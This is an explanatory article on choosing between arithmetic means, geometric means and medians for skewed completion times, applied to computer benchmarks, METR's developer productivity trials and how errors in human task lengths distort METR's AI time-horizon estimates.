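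Bootstrapping only partly solves the problem. It draws many new samples from the observed data and builds the interval from the variation between them, but no resampled dataset can contain an attempt slower than the slowest one observed. Owen tested several bootstraps on samples of 2 to 20 observations from a lognormal with a sigma of 1. One widely used version, the bias-corrected accelerated bootstrap, missed about as often as the ordinary interval. The version with the highest coverage, which counts each observation either twice or not at all, exceeded 95% for samples of up to 19, but its intervals were very long. Even on ten observations from the less skewed exponential distribution, they were on average 3.5 times as long as ordinary ones.

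No method for estimating the mean works in every case, because very rare attempts can change the mean without appearing in the sample. If one attempt in a million takes a billion minutes, such attempts raise the true mean by 1,000 minutes, but a sample of 100 will almost certainly contain none of them. Owen describes a 1956 theorem of Bahadur and Savage showing that if an analyst assumes only that the mean is finite, no confidence interval for it can guarantee its stated coverage and still be informative. The analyst therefore has to assume something about the slow tail, such as a lognormal shape or a maximum possible time, and neither assumption is easy to verify with a small sample.

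### When the tail is not lognormal

The usual alternative to a lognormal tail is a Pareto tail, in which the probability of exceeding a time x is proportional to x^(−a) for some exponent a. If a is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, and if a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite too. The standard deviation of any sample is still finite, so you can't tell from a calculated value alone that the true one is infinite.

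With an exponent of 1.5, the sample mean approaches the true mean, but the typical error shrinks with the cube root of n instead of the square root, so halving it takes eight times as many observations instead of four. With an exponent a below 1, the law of large numbers does not apply, and the typical sum of n values grows as n^(1/a). If a were 0.5, doubling the number of observations would typically double their average.

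In a small sample, a lognormal can look like a distribution with an infinite mean. Romeo and colleagues point out that when n is much smaller than C², where C is the coefficient of variation, the most likely sum of n lognormal values grows as n^(5/2). This is the same rate as for a Pareto with an exponent of 2/5, whose mean is infinite. Unlike the Pareto sum, the lognormal sum eventually grows in proportion to n.

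The two distributions can also be very similar across the bulk of the data. The longest tenth of cases account for 46% of the total in both a Pareto with an exponent of 1.5 and a lognormal with a sigma of 1.19. The longest thousandth account for 10% of the total in the Pareto but only 3% in the lognormal. A sample of 100 observations will usually include no cases from the longest thousandth of either distribution.

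*Gibrat's law for cities* (2009) explains the resemblance by treating the lognormal as a Pareto whose exponent slowly increases. At a time x, the local slope of the lognormal's density corresponds to an exponent of ln(x/median) / sigma². With a sigma of 2, this exponent is 0.6 at ten times the median and 1.2 at a hundred times the median. Because the exponent changes so gradually, a stretch of the tail looks almost straight on logarithmic axes, as a Pareto tail would. With a sigma of 0.78, the exponent is already 3.8 at ten times the median, so the curve bends quickly, but attempts that slow are so rare that the analyst has very few data points to reveal the bend.

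*Are your data really Pareto distributed?* (2013) examines two plots that analysts often use to identify a Pareto tail. A Zipf plot shows the share of cases above each value on logarithmic axes. A mean excess plot shows the average amount by which cases above each threshold exceed it. Both plots should be straight lines for Pareto data, but they can also look straight for lognormal data, and the curvature in a mean excess plot may appear only with many observations, so the plots are better for ruling out a Pareto distribution than for confirming one.

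A formal test can do better with the same data. According to *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018), the Pareto is a limiting case of a lognormal cut off at a lower limit. A lognormal can therefore always fit the tail at least as well as a Pareto. This means the test can reject the Pareto in favour of the lognormal but, strictly speaking, can never reject the lognormal family.

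*The power law in human mobility is a mixture artifact* (2026), a study of the distances people travel, shows how many observations it can take to distinguish a lognormal from a Pareto tail. It analyses subsamples of 1,000 to two million trips from one dataset. With a few thousand trips, 14% to 16% of the data appear to form a Pareto tail, but that tail has disappeared by 10,000. A test that compares the two distributions directly favours the lognormal even with 1,000 trips, and much more strongly with more data. A direct comparison can therefore work on samples where a search for a Pareto tail misleads, but METR's original suite had fewer than 300 successful attempts, well below the study's smallest subsample.

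A small sample may not show that the data come from two groups. Singh, Singh and Engelhardt (1997), in *The Lognormal Distribution in Environmental Applications*, simulated 15 pollution measurements, ten from a bell curve centred on 100 and five from another centred on 1,000. The combined data passed two standard tests for a lognormal distribution. A lognormal fitted to the logarithms of the 15 values has a long upper tail that neither group has, and its C is about 4.2, compared with 1.1 for the true mixture.

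This matters for completion times if fast and slow groups attempt the same tasks. In the hypothetical pool of half contractors and half maintainers, where the maintainers work ten times as fast, the overall sigma is about 1.4. If the times were lognormal with that sigma, it would take about 600 observations to estimate the arithmetic mean with a 10% standard error. With the mixture, it would take about 210, barely more than the 190 required for the geometric mean. Much of the pool's spread comes from the gap between the groups, which doesn't make extremely slow attempts more common. A large sigma is therefore evidence of an unstable mean only if the upper tail is roughly lognormal or heavier.

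The arithmetic mean can also be unreliable when the logarithms of the times vary little. For a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5, the logarithms have a standard deviation of only 0.67, less than Barry's 0.78, but the times themselves have infinite variance. Estimating the geometric mean with a 10% standard error takes only about 44 observations, while the standard error of the arithmetic mean is infinite at any sample size. The geometric mean is therefore reliable under a much wider range of assumptions about the tail than the arithmetic mean.

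### The widths in METR's data

If people's times on the same task are lognormal with a sigma of 0.78, the arithmetic mean is only somewhat less precise than the geometric mean. With four successful attempts, the standard error is 46% for the arithmetic mean and about 41% for the geometric mean. Both errors are large mainly because there are only four attempts.

The geometric mean has a larger advantage if the slow tail is heavier than the lognormal's. METR's data don't rule out a log-logistic distribution, which has a Pareto tail. With the same sigma of 0.78, its tail exponent and C² are both about 2.3, compared with a C² of 0.84 for the lognormal. The arithmetic mean would then need about 230 observations instead of 84 for a 10% standard error, and its standard error with four attempts would be 76%. The geometric mean would still need about 61 observations for a 10% standard error. The log-logistic's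 variance is finite at this sigma but becomes infinite once sigma exceeds 0.91. Even at 0.78, its kurtosis is infinite, so the usual standard error of the sample variance doesn't exist.

When completion times across tasks of different lengths follow a lognormal distribution with a sigma of 3 or more, the arithmetic mean is useless at any sample size evaluators could realistically collect. At a sigma of 3, a random sample of 228 tasks has a 73% chance of including none of the very long tasks that account for half the total time.

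METR's suite is also that broad, but its 30-hour limit keeps the variance small. Under the same assumptions about the spread of task lengths as before, the suite's C is about 2.0, compared with over 300 for a lognormal with the same sigma. For 228 tasks drawn independently from a population with the suite's spread, the standard error would be about 13% for the arithmetic mean and 23% for the geometric mean, making the arithmetic mean more precise.

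That precision depends on the 30-hour limit. If the HCAST tasks ran up to 60 hours, with the same number of tasks spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the suite's arithmetic mean would rise by 78% and its geometric mean by 27%. The arithmetic mean is therefore stable mainly as a measure of how long METR's longest tasks are.

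## What the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the median each answer

Whether an average is reliable depends on the question it is used to answer, however precise it is. A manager who pays the five programmers by the minute owes them for 750 minutes, which is five times the arithmetic mean of 150. Five times the geometric mean is only 306 minutes, and five times the median is 200. But a sixth programmer who sets aside 150 minutes will probably finish early, because four of the first five needed an hour or less.

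### Totals, deadlines and ratios

The arithmetic mean is the right average for estimating totals, such as budgets, total labour and expected costs, because a total is the number of cases times their arithmetic mean, whatever the shape of the distribution. If completion times are lognormal, allowing the median time for every task covers 74% of the expected total time when sigma is 0.78, but only 14% when sigma is 2.

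The geometric mean also hides differences in how long the slowest tasks take. Suppose two teams both have a median time of one hour, but sigma is 0.5 for the first team and 1.5 for the second. Their geometric means are the same, yet the second team's tasks take 2.7 times as long on average. A small sample gives a poor estimate of the second team's arithmetic mean, but switching to the geometric mean doesn't make the manager's bill any more predictable, because it still includes the slow tasks.

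For someone with a single task and a deadline, the median is the time within which an attempt has an even chance of finishing. The chance of finishing within the arithmetic mean of a lognormal depends on sigma, and is 65% when sigma is 0.78 and 84% when sigma is 2. The time needed to be 90% sure of finishing also depends on sigma, so it can't be calculated from an average alone. It is 2.7 times the median when sigma is 0.78 and 13 times the median when sigma is 2.

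The median can often be calculated even when some attempts are unfinished. If the slowest of the five programmers had given up after two hours, the median would still be 40 minutes, but calculating either mean would require guessing the missing time. However, the median ignores much of the information in the data. For lognormal times, the sample median needs about 57% more observations than the geometric mean to estimate the same quantity equally well. But the geometric mean estimates the median only if the logarithms are roughly symmetric, and for the five programmers the geometric mean is 61 minutes while the median is 40.

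The geometric mean is most useful for ratios. If a new tool halves the time for one task and doubles it for another, the two ratios have an arithmetic mean of 1.25, which suggests that the tool slows people down by 25%. Their geometric mean is 1, or no change. Changing the units for one task, such as from hours to seconds, also doesn't affect the ratio between two programmers' geometric means, but it would change the ratio between their arithmetic means. The geometric mean is also steadier in small samples, especially when sigma is large.

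METR's human times suit the geometric mean, because the success curve needs a typical length for each task and not a total.

However, the geometric mean is sensitive to very small values. If the fastest of the five programmers had guessed the answer in 12 seconds instead of working for 20 minutes, the arithmetic mean would fall only from 150 to 146 minutes, but the geometric mean would fall from 61 to 24. *Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms* (2021) describes how researchers who compare optimisation software usually deal with this: they add a constant to every time, take the geometric mean, and subtract the constant again. With a constant of 10 minutes, the lucky guess lowers this shifted geometric mean from 66 minutes to 51. The result depends on the constant, however, and the analyst has to choose it.

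### The dispute over computer benchmarks

Computer designers have argued about averages since the 1980s. They run a suite of programs on each machine and want one number for its speed. Analysts often normalise the results first, dividing each program's time by its time on a reference machine. Fleming and Wallace argued in *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986) that the geometric mean is the correct summary of normalised results, because it ranks the machines in the same order whichever is the reference.

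The arithmetic mean of ratios can give contradictory results. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026), a study of how fast different code fixes run, gives the example of two sources of fixes, A and B. A's code takes half as long as B's in one case and twice as long in another. The mean ratio is 1.25 whether the analyst divides A's times by B's or B's by A's, so each source appears slower than the other.

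Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". He took the time a computer needs for a specified amount of work as the ultimate measure of its performance. He illustrated the problem with figures from Fleming and Wallace's paper, in which the weights are each program's share of the workload.

| | Weight | Processor X | Processor Y | Processor Z |
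|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1, time | 0.6 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Program 2, time | 0.4 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Weighted arithmetic mean | | 28 | 38 | 32 |
| Weighted geometric mean | | 26.4 | 23.0 | 30.3 |

Processor Y is the slowest by the arithmetic mean but the fastest by the geometric mean. A user with this workload would wait longest for Y. Smith acknowledged that Fleming and Wallace had also recommended the arithmetic mean for raw times, using these figures to show why. They disagreed about normalised results, and Smith advised averaging the raw times first and normalising afterwards.

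In another of Smith's examples, one computer runs two programs in 1 second and 1,000 seconds, and another runs them in 10 and 100 seconds. Both have a geometric mean of 32 seconds, but the first takes 9.1 times as long in total. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a supplement to a textbook on computer architecture, discusses a pair of computers with the same 9.1-fold difference. Those two would take the same total time only for a user who ran the first program 100 times as often as the second. For three or more computers, there is generally no workload whose total times match the geometric means.

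Smith defends the arithmetic mean for times, not speeds. Both programs in his example involve the same amount of calculation. The first computer runs one program at 100 million operations per second and the other at 0.1 million, so the arithmetic mean of its speeds is 50 million. The second computer's mean is 5.5 million. The first computer therefore appears nine times as fast, although it takes nine times as long to run both programs. The correct average for speeds is the harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. Here it equals total work divided by total time.

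There is also a good argument for the geometric mean. SPEC, an industry consortium that publishes computer benchmarks, illustrates its objection to the arithmetic mean with a system that scores 1 on one test and 100 on another. A 10% improvement on the first test raises the arithmetic mean by 0.1%, while a 10% improvement on the second raises it by 10%. The geometric mean rises by 4.9% in both cases.

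Mashey, one of SPEC's founders, argued in *Summarizing Benchmarks Is No Mean Feat* that the dispute had lasted so long because people treated a statistical question as an algebraic one. *Confusion by All Means* (Iqbal and John, 2010) describes the two situations he distinguished. A user who knows which programs will run, and how often, should calculate the total time, as Smith recommends. But a public benchmark suite is usually a sample of the many programs that unknown users might run, and Mashey thought speed ratios across such programs were roughly lognormal. He therefore favoured the geometric mean, accompanied by a measure of spread.

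Iqbal and John tested the lognormal claim on SPEC's published results for 2,125 machines, each of which had run 12 integer programs. The Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard check for a bell curve, rejected the lognormal for 75% of the machines. Most of the failures came from a single program, a simulation of quantum mechanics that some compilers could split across several processors. Without it, more than 97% of the machines passed. But with only 11 programs per machine, the test could easily miss a moderate departure from the lognormal, so this is weak evidence for the exact shape. Outliers like this program also affect the geometric mean. If a manufacturer makes one of 12 programs 20 times faster, the arithmetic mean of the speed ratios rises by a factor of 2.6 and the geometric mean rises by 28%.

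Mashey's argument is incomplete because even perfectly lognormal times don't determine which average to use. Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, considers a program whose sections have lognormal running times. The version with the smallest geometric mean may not have the shortest total running time, which is what the user cares about. Nematallah advises deciding first which quantity matters and whether equal absolute changes or equal relative changes in it should count the same. The arithmetic mean of the times is appropriate for minutes saved, and the geometric mean for percentage improvements. This rule is consistent with both Smith and SPEC, who were answering different questions. Nematallah also recommends the geometric mean for the "expected value" of lognormal data, but the geometric mean estimates the median, which is lower than the expected value.

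The choice of average can change the ranking of AI systems. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much 16 coding agents could speed up 32 scientific programs. Its main score is the average share of running time saved, so a twofold speed-up earns 50%, a tenfold speed-up 90% and a hundredfold speed-up 99%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first on this score with 67.4%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 59.4%. But Opus came first by the geometric mean of the speed-ups, with 3.94 against Sonnet's 3.83.

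Anthropic's safety system stopped three Opus runs, which count as failures and explain part of the gap in the main score. Opus scored 65.6% on the other 29 tasks. Which agent ranks higher also depends on how much credit an agent gets for very large speed-ups, which raise the geometric mean a lot but save little additional time. If all 32 programs had originally taken equally long, and users kept the original wherever an agent failed, the whole suite would run 3.1 times as fast with Sonnet's programs and 2.5 times as fast with Opus's, so a user who has to run everything should prefer Sonnet's.

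### Estimating the arithmetic mean from logarithms

Someone who needs a total but has only a small, skewed sample can avoid the raw sample mean. The analyst calculates m, the average of the logarithms, and s, their standard deviation, and substitutes them for mu and sigma in the formula for a lognormal's mean:

estimated mean = exp(m + s²/2)

If the times really are lognormal, this makes better use of the data. The variance of the exponent is

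sigma²/n + sigma⁴/(2(n − 1))

where the first term comes from the error in m and the second from the error in s². With a sigma of 2, a standard error of about 10% requires roughly 1,200 observations, compared with 5,360 for the sample mean. With a sigma of 0.78 it requires 79 instead of 84, which is hardly worth the trouble.

The method is sensitive to errors in sigma because it squares sigma and then puts it in an exponent. An analyst who estimates sigma as 1.7 when it is 1.5 gets an answer that is 38% too high. With about 30 observations, an error of that size is one standard error, so it would be common. The same proportional error when sigma is 0.78 raises the answer by only 9%.

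The method also relies on the slow tail being lognormal. If the times follow a log-logistic distribution with a sigma of 1.5, their true mean is 5.0 times the median, but the formula gives 3.1 times, even with unlimited data. The formula can also overestimate the mean, as it does by 12% for the hypothetical pool of half contractors and half maintainers. The sample mean has no such systematic error.

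Even for lognormal data, simple substitution overestimates the mean on average, because an s² that is too high raises the result by more than an s² that is equally too low reduces it. *Estimate Parameters of a Lognormal Distribution (Original Scale)*, a manual page for the statistical language R, gives the exact size of this bias. With ten observations, the average estimate is 8% above the true mean when sigma is 1 and 2.3 times the true mean when sigma is 2.

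In 1941 Finney derived a correction for this bias. His estimator replaces exp(s²/2) with a smaller multiplier that depends on the number of observations, and it has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimator for lognormal data. For the five programmers, it lowers the estimate from 150 minutes to 117.

For the five programmers, the ordinary confidence interval around the sample mean runs from −163 to 463 minutes. Cox's method instead builds a symmetric interval around m + s²/2, using the variance above with s in place of sigma, and takes the exponential of both ends. Olsson modified the method for small samples by using Student's t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in s. In his simulations with a sigma of 1 and five observations, the modified interval contained the true mean 93.5% of the time, compared with 83% for the ordinary interval.

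The modified interval for the five programmers runs from 13 minutes to 28 hours. That is too wide to be useful for planning, but it accurately reflects how little we can learn about their long-run average from five such times.

A common mistake is to leave out the s²/2 term, calculate an interval for the average logarithm, and convert its ends back into times. This gives an interval for the median. In Olsson's simulations, it contained the true arithmetic mean in 86% of samples of five but only 0.1% of samples of 100, because more data narrowed the interval around the median.

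The errors in m + s²/2 are skewed, because s² can be far too high but can't fall below zero. Cox's method treats them as symmetric. Land's method corrects this by using tabulated factors that depend on s and the sample size, and its intervals usually extend further upwards than downwards. According to R Documentation, a simulation study by Parkin and colleagues found that none of the approximate methods they tested, including Cox's, worked very well with fewer than 20 observations. They tested distributions with a coefficient of variation of up to 5 (a sigma of 1.8), so this finding is compatible with Olsson's better results for a sigma of 1.

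All these corrections assume lognormal data. In 1992, the United States Environmental Protection Agency told staff assessing polluted sites to use Land's method, but in some of its later guidance it strongly recommends against lognormal models for environmental data.

### METR's trial of AI tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which reports one of METR's best-known results, compares average completion times directly. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

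Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, and METR gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for this slowdown. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their times by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut them by 20%.

Becker and colleagues set out to measure the ratio of expected completion times, which is a ratio of arithmetic means. They estimated it with a log-linear model:

log(time) = alpha + beta × AI + delta × log(forecast) + error

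Here AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. The forecast is the developer's estimate of the time without AI, and including it adjusts for the task's difficulty. The model is fitted to log times, so beta is the difference in average log time between tasks that allowed AI and tasks with the same forecast that didn't. Its exponential, 1.19, is the ratio of their geometric mean times.

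To convert this into a ratio of arithmetic means, take the exponential of both sides and average over the errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, each group's arithmetic mean includes a factor of exp(sigma²/2), where sigma is the standard deviation of the errors in that group. Hence

ratio of arithmetic means = exp(beta) × exp((sigma₁² − sigma₀²)/2)

where sigma₁ applies with AI allowed and sigma₀ without. The second factor disappears only if the two sigmas are equal. Becker and colleagues state a slightly more general condition in an appendix, that the error must be independent of whether AI was allowed.

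AI might plausibly change the spread by finishing some tasks almost at once and misleading developers for hours on others. If sigma were, for illustration, 1.0 without AI and 1.1 with it, the second factor would be 1.11, and a 19% increase in the geometric mean would become a 32% increase in the arithmetic mean. If AI instead reduced sigma from 1.0 to 0.81, the total time would be the same in both groups even though the typical task took 19% longer.

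The real correction is probably smaller. The forecasts account for much of the variation between tasks, and the width of the confidence interval implies that the remaining errors have a sigma of about 0.62. If sigma were 0.62 without AI and 10% higher with it, the arithmetic mean would increase by 24%. Becker and colleagues found no heteroskedasticity, which supports the assumption of equal spread. But with 136 tasks in one group and 110 in the other, a 10% difference in sigma is about one standard error, so they could easily have missed it.

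They also calculated the ratio of arithmetic means directly, without the model, and found that tasks took 34% longer with AI allowed. They attribute the difference between this and the model's 19% to chance, since the tasks with AI allowed happened to be harder. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes without AI on average, compared with 106 minutes for the others. If actual times rise in proportion to forecasts, adjusting for this reduces 34% to about 22%, which accounts for most of the difference. The median forecasts were almost identical, which suggests that the group with AI allowed received a few more long tasks, and these affect the arithmetic mean much more than the geometric mean.

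The slowdown was similar when the regression dropped the forecasts, used forecasts of times with AI, or allowed for differences between developers. About 12% of the tasks had no recorded time for the revisions that follow a code review, and Becker and colleagues found that extreme assumptions about those times changed the slowdown to 14% or 23%. For tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% using the length of the recordings and 24% using the developers' own records. Nearly every percentile of the completion times was also higher with AI allowed. The result is therefore a slowdown whichever average is used, but its size depends on the average.

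The comparison with the developers' beliefs mixes three kinds of average. The forecast of 24% is a ratio of arithmetic means, the later estimate of 20% is an arithmetic mean of the ratios that developers reported, and the measured 19% is a ratio of geometric means. Mixing them makes too little difference to explain why developers expected a saving and got a delay, but it would matter more in a study where the figures were close together.

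The trial provides little evidence about very long tasks, because Becker and colleagues asked for tasks of at most two hours, with longer ones broken into parts. A company that wants to predict its total labour costs would also need to know how AI affects projects that run for weeks.

### Why METR distrusts its follow-up data

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time when AI was allowed (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less (15% less to 9% more). But METR (2026) warned in February that these figures are an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI.

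The main problem is that the experiment lost the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. One participant completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

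METR thinks its estimates of the time saved are probably too low, and using a different average would not restore the tasks missing from its data. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose 5% of all tasks are like that, and the rest take 2 hours either way. AI then reduces the geometric mean by 11% and the arithmetic mean by 31%. An experiment without those tasks would find no saving by either measure, and the error would be much larger for the arithmetic mean, which is the one that reflects total hours.

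*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates an overall speed-up of about 6% in METR's data, with values from 5% to 25% depending on the context. Reweighting the data towards the tasks and developers likely to be missing gives 20%, but the author deliberately chose assumptions that favour a high figure and doesn't offer it as a best guess.

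METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments. It is also considering a return to fixed tasks, which would stop developers from choosing what to submit. In May it published a survey with separate questions about how much AI increases people's speed and how much it increases the value of what they produce. METR (2026) calls surveys "flawed but useful". The main flaw it cites is that respondents find complex quantitative questions hard to answer accurately.

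## How errors in human times affect the time horizon

METR's productivity trials compare completion times directly, so their results can depend on the choice of average. The time horizon comes from passes and failures, so it is not the sample mean of times that the third premise of the argument against the sample mean requires it to be. Errors in human times can still affect it, because those times are on the success curve's horizontal axis. METR's model treats the times as exact, although sigma is 0.78 for one successful attempt and 1.05 for one expert estimate.

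An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor multiplies every time horizon by that factor too, because the curve depends only on the ratio t/h. If every human time were 25% too long, every horizon would also be 25% too long, and beta would not change. ErnestScribbler finds that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Errors that differ from task to task are more troublesome, because they don't cancel out even when overestimates and underestimates are equally common.

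### Why strong models look stronger than they are

A task that METR lists at 24 hours may be a 12-hour task that someone overestimated or a 48-hour task that someone underestimated. The suite contains many more tasks near 12 hours than near 48, so an overestimate is the more likely mistake. Barry therefore argues in his research note for METR that most of the longest tasks are probably shorter than listed. If so, an AI system that passes them appears to handle longer work than it does.

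The size of the effect is easy to derive if the logarithms of the true lengths follow a bell curve. Let m be the mean of those logarithms and V their variance. METR records the true log length plus an independent, normally distributed error with variance v. The reliability of the recorded lengths is

r = V / (V + v)

which is 1 if there is no error and falls towards 0 as the error grows. Now take all the tasks with the same recorded log length w. By a standard result for normal distributions, their true log lengths have an average of

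m + r × (w − m)

This average lies closer to the centre of the suite than w does. The true log lengths are spread symmetrically around it, and the logistic curve is symmetric around its midpoint. The AI system therefore passes half of these tasks when their average true log length equals ln(h), where h is its true 50% horizon. Setting the two equal and solving for w gives

observed log horizon = m + (ln(h) − m) / r

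Dividing by r moves the estimated horizon away from the centre, so the estimate is too high for systems whose true horizon is above the centre and too low for those below it.

For example, suppose the centre is 30 minutes, the true log lengths have a standard deviation of 2.5, and each recorded length comes from one successful attempt. Then V is 6.25, v is 0.78², or 0.61, and r is 0.91. A true horizon of 8 hours is 16 times the centre. Raising 16 to the power 1/r gives 21, so the measured horizon is 21 times 30 minutes, or about 10.5 hours. The table shows the same calculation for other sources of human times and for a much weaker system.

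| How METR obtained every length | Error variance | r | Observed horizon if the true one is 8 hours | Observed horizon if the true one is 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of four attempts | 0.15 | 0.98 | 8.6 hours | 112 seconds |
| One attempt | 0.61 | 0.91 | 10.5 hours | 92 seconds |
| Expert estimate | 1.10 | 0.85 | 13.0 hours | 74 seconds |

The real suite mixes these sources. Experts supplied most of the longest task lengths, so the bottom row is the most relevant for the strongest systems. The shortest tasks have much more accurate times, so the table probably overstates the loss for weak systems.

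The bell curve is also only a rough description of METR's suite. Where tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, a task of any given length has as many longer tasks near it as shorter ones, so the errors cause no shift. The shift appears near the upper end, where there are few or no longer tasks. Suppose true lengths are spread evenly on that scale up to 30 hours, with none longer, and experts estimate all of them with a sigma of 1.05. Tasks estimated at one hour would take about an hour, but those estimated at 8 hours would typically take 6.5, and those estimated at 30 hours would typically take 13. The measured horizon would then be nearly right for a system with a true horizon of an hour, but much too high for one with a true horizon near the top of the suite.

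All this assumes that an estimate equals the true length plus an unrelated error. That is reasonable for one person's measured time, but experts may already allow for their own uncertainty when they estimate. An expert who can't tell whether a task would take 4 hours or 16 might write down 8. If all experts did this and were right on average, tasks estimated at 8 hours would typically take 8 hours, and the 50% horizon would need no correction. METR could check this on the tasks that have both an estimate and measured times, by testing whether tasks with estimates twice as long take people twice as long. If they take less than twice as long, at least some of the correction is justified.

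Other errors push the horizon down, such as the bias from counting only successful attempts. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may also assign stronger baseliners to harder tasks. Their faster times would make the hardest tasks look too short, but nobody outside METR has the data to test this.

### Why the curve flattens

Errors in length also make the success curve less steep, for two reasons. The stretching in the derivation above moves the whole curve away from the centre of the suite and so spreads it over a wider range of recorded lengths. Tasks with the same recorded length also have different true lengths, so the observed success rate at each recorded length averages over easier and harder tasks.

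This averaging lowers success rates that are above 50%. A system with a beta of 0.8 has an 80% chance of success on a task at its 80% horizon if the listed length is correct. That chance falls to 57% if the task is really four times as long as listed, and rises to 92% if it is a quarter as long. The average of these two is 75%, because success rates near the top have more room to fall than to rise. An analyst therefore has to look at shorter listed lengths to find tasks that the system passes 80% of the time, which lowers the 80% horizon.

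For a strong system, the stretching and the averaging partly offset each other. With a beta of 0.8 and the same assumptions as in the first example, a system with a true 50% horizon of 30 minutes has an estimated 80% horizon of 3.9 minutes instead of 5.3. For the system with a true 50% horizon of 8 hours, the stretching raises the 80% horizon about as much as the averaging lowers it, so the estimate is 82 minutes instead of 85. However, the estimate of that system's 50% horizon is almost a third too high.

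### Adding noise to estimate the effect of noise

Barry could not remove the errors from METR's task lengths because nobody knows the true values, so he used SIMEX (simulation-extrapolation). This method adds more error to the data in controlled steps, tracks how the result changes, and extrapolates back to estimate the result without error.

He multiplied the task lengths by random lognormal factors and fitted the time horizons again. For a task with n successful attempts, the extra error had a variance of lambda × 0.78²/n. For an expert's estimate, it had a variance of lambda × 1.05². A lambda of 1 thus adds about as much error as the data already contain. Barry left the single-step tasks alone, and he created 200 noisy datasets for each value of lambda. He then fitted the relationship

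horizon with added noise / original horizon = exp(b × lambda)

and set lambda to −1, which stands for removing the error that was there from the start.

The derivation above supports the exponential form. Since 1/r equals 1 + v/V, the log of the observed horizon rises linearly with the error variance. In the first example, SIMEX would therefore bring the observed 10.5 hours back to exactly 8. The extrapolation is less secure for the real suite, which has a hard upper limit and lengths that don't follow a bell curve.

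Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon when Barry wrote in March 2026. The method lowers its 50% horizon under METR's standard model by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. The simple formula gives a similar result. With a centre of 30 minutes, a log spread of 2.5 and expert-sized errors, an observed horizon of 12 hours corresponds to a true one of about 7.5 hours. The agreement is partly luck, since the centre and spread are round numbers, but it makes a correction of this size plausible.

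With added noise similar to what Barry thinks the data already contain, 95% of the results for Opus 4.6 range from no change to a 150% increase in the horizon. The published horizon could therefore be about right or more than twice the true value, depending on the particular errors in METR's task lengths. Barry thinks the errors could account for roughly 30% of the strongest systems' 50% horizons, but he can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. For 80% horizons, he suggests an increase of about 20%, with a plausible range of 0% to 50%.

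The corrected horizon also depends on the sigma assumed for expert estimates, because the exponent of the correction is proportional to the variance. If expert estimates cause nearly all of the distortion for Opus 4.6, lowering sigma from 1.05 to 0.9 would give a corrected horizon of 8.6 hours, and raising it to 1.3 would give about 6 hours. Errors may also be correlated within a family of similar tasks. If one researcher estimated them all and was consistently too pessimistic, adding more tasks to that family would not reduce the error.

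Barry found little effect on the 50% horizons of systems released before Claude Opus 4.5, as would be expected if the distortion comes mainly from the longest tasks in the suite. The 80% horizons were too low for all systems, because the averaging affects weak and strong systems alike.

In a much simpler test, Barry reduced every task length above 8 hours to 8 hours. This lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by 10% to 15% and had less effect on older systems and on 80% horizons. Some horizons stayed above 8 hours even though no task was then longer than that, because the fitted curve for a system that passes most 8-hour tasks crosses 50% at a longer task length. He concludes that gross overestimates of the longest tasks don't explain the long horizons.

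Capping is a limited test, though. It doesn't correct a two-hour task that METR lists at six hours, and it shortens tasks that really do take 20 hours. Barry also points out that shortening tasks would lower the horizons whether or not the original lengths were wrong.

### How failures on easy tasks distort the fit

Noisy task lengths distort time horizons more because the horizons are sensitive to the slope of METR's logistic curve. Suppose a system passes 70% of two-hour tasks. If the slope, beta, is 0.8, its 50% horizon is 5.8 hours and its 80% horizon is 61 minutes. If beta is 0.6, the same success rate implies a 50% horizon of 8.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 49 minutes. Anything that makes the curve shallower can therefore raise the 50% horizon and lower the 80% horizon, even if the system's success rate on two-hour tasks stays the same.

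Failures on very easy tasks make the curve shallower. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a beta of 1, the logistic curve predicts that a system will fail a 43-second task only once in 1,000 attempts. Real systems fail such tasks more often, for reasons that have little to do with length. METR's fitting method scores each result by the logarithm of its predicted probability, so one failure predicted at 1 in 1,000 carries the same penalty as ten failures predicted at one half. Lowering beta to 0.6 raises the predicted failure rate on the 43-second task to 1.6%, which makes the penalty much smaller. The fit then loses some accuracy on long tasks to accommodate a few failures on short ones.

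Barry tested this by counting every Opus 4.6 attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This made the model's record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Those figures imply that beta rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9.

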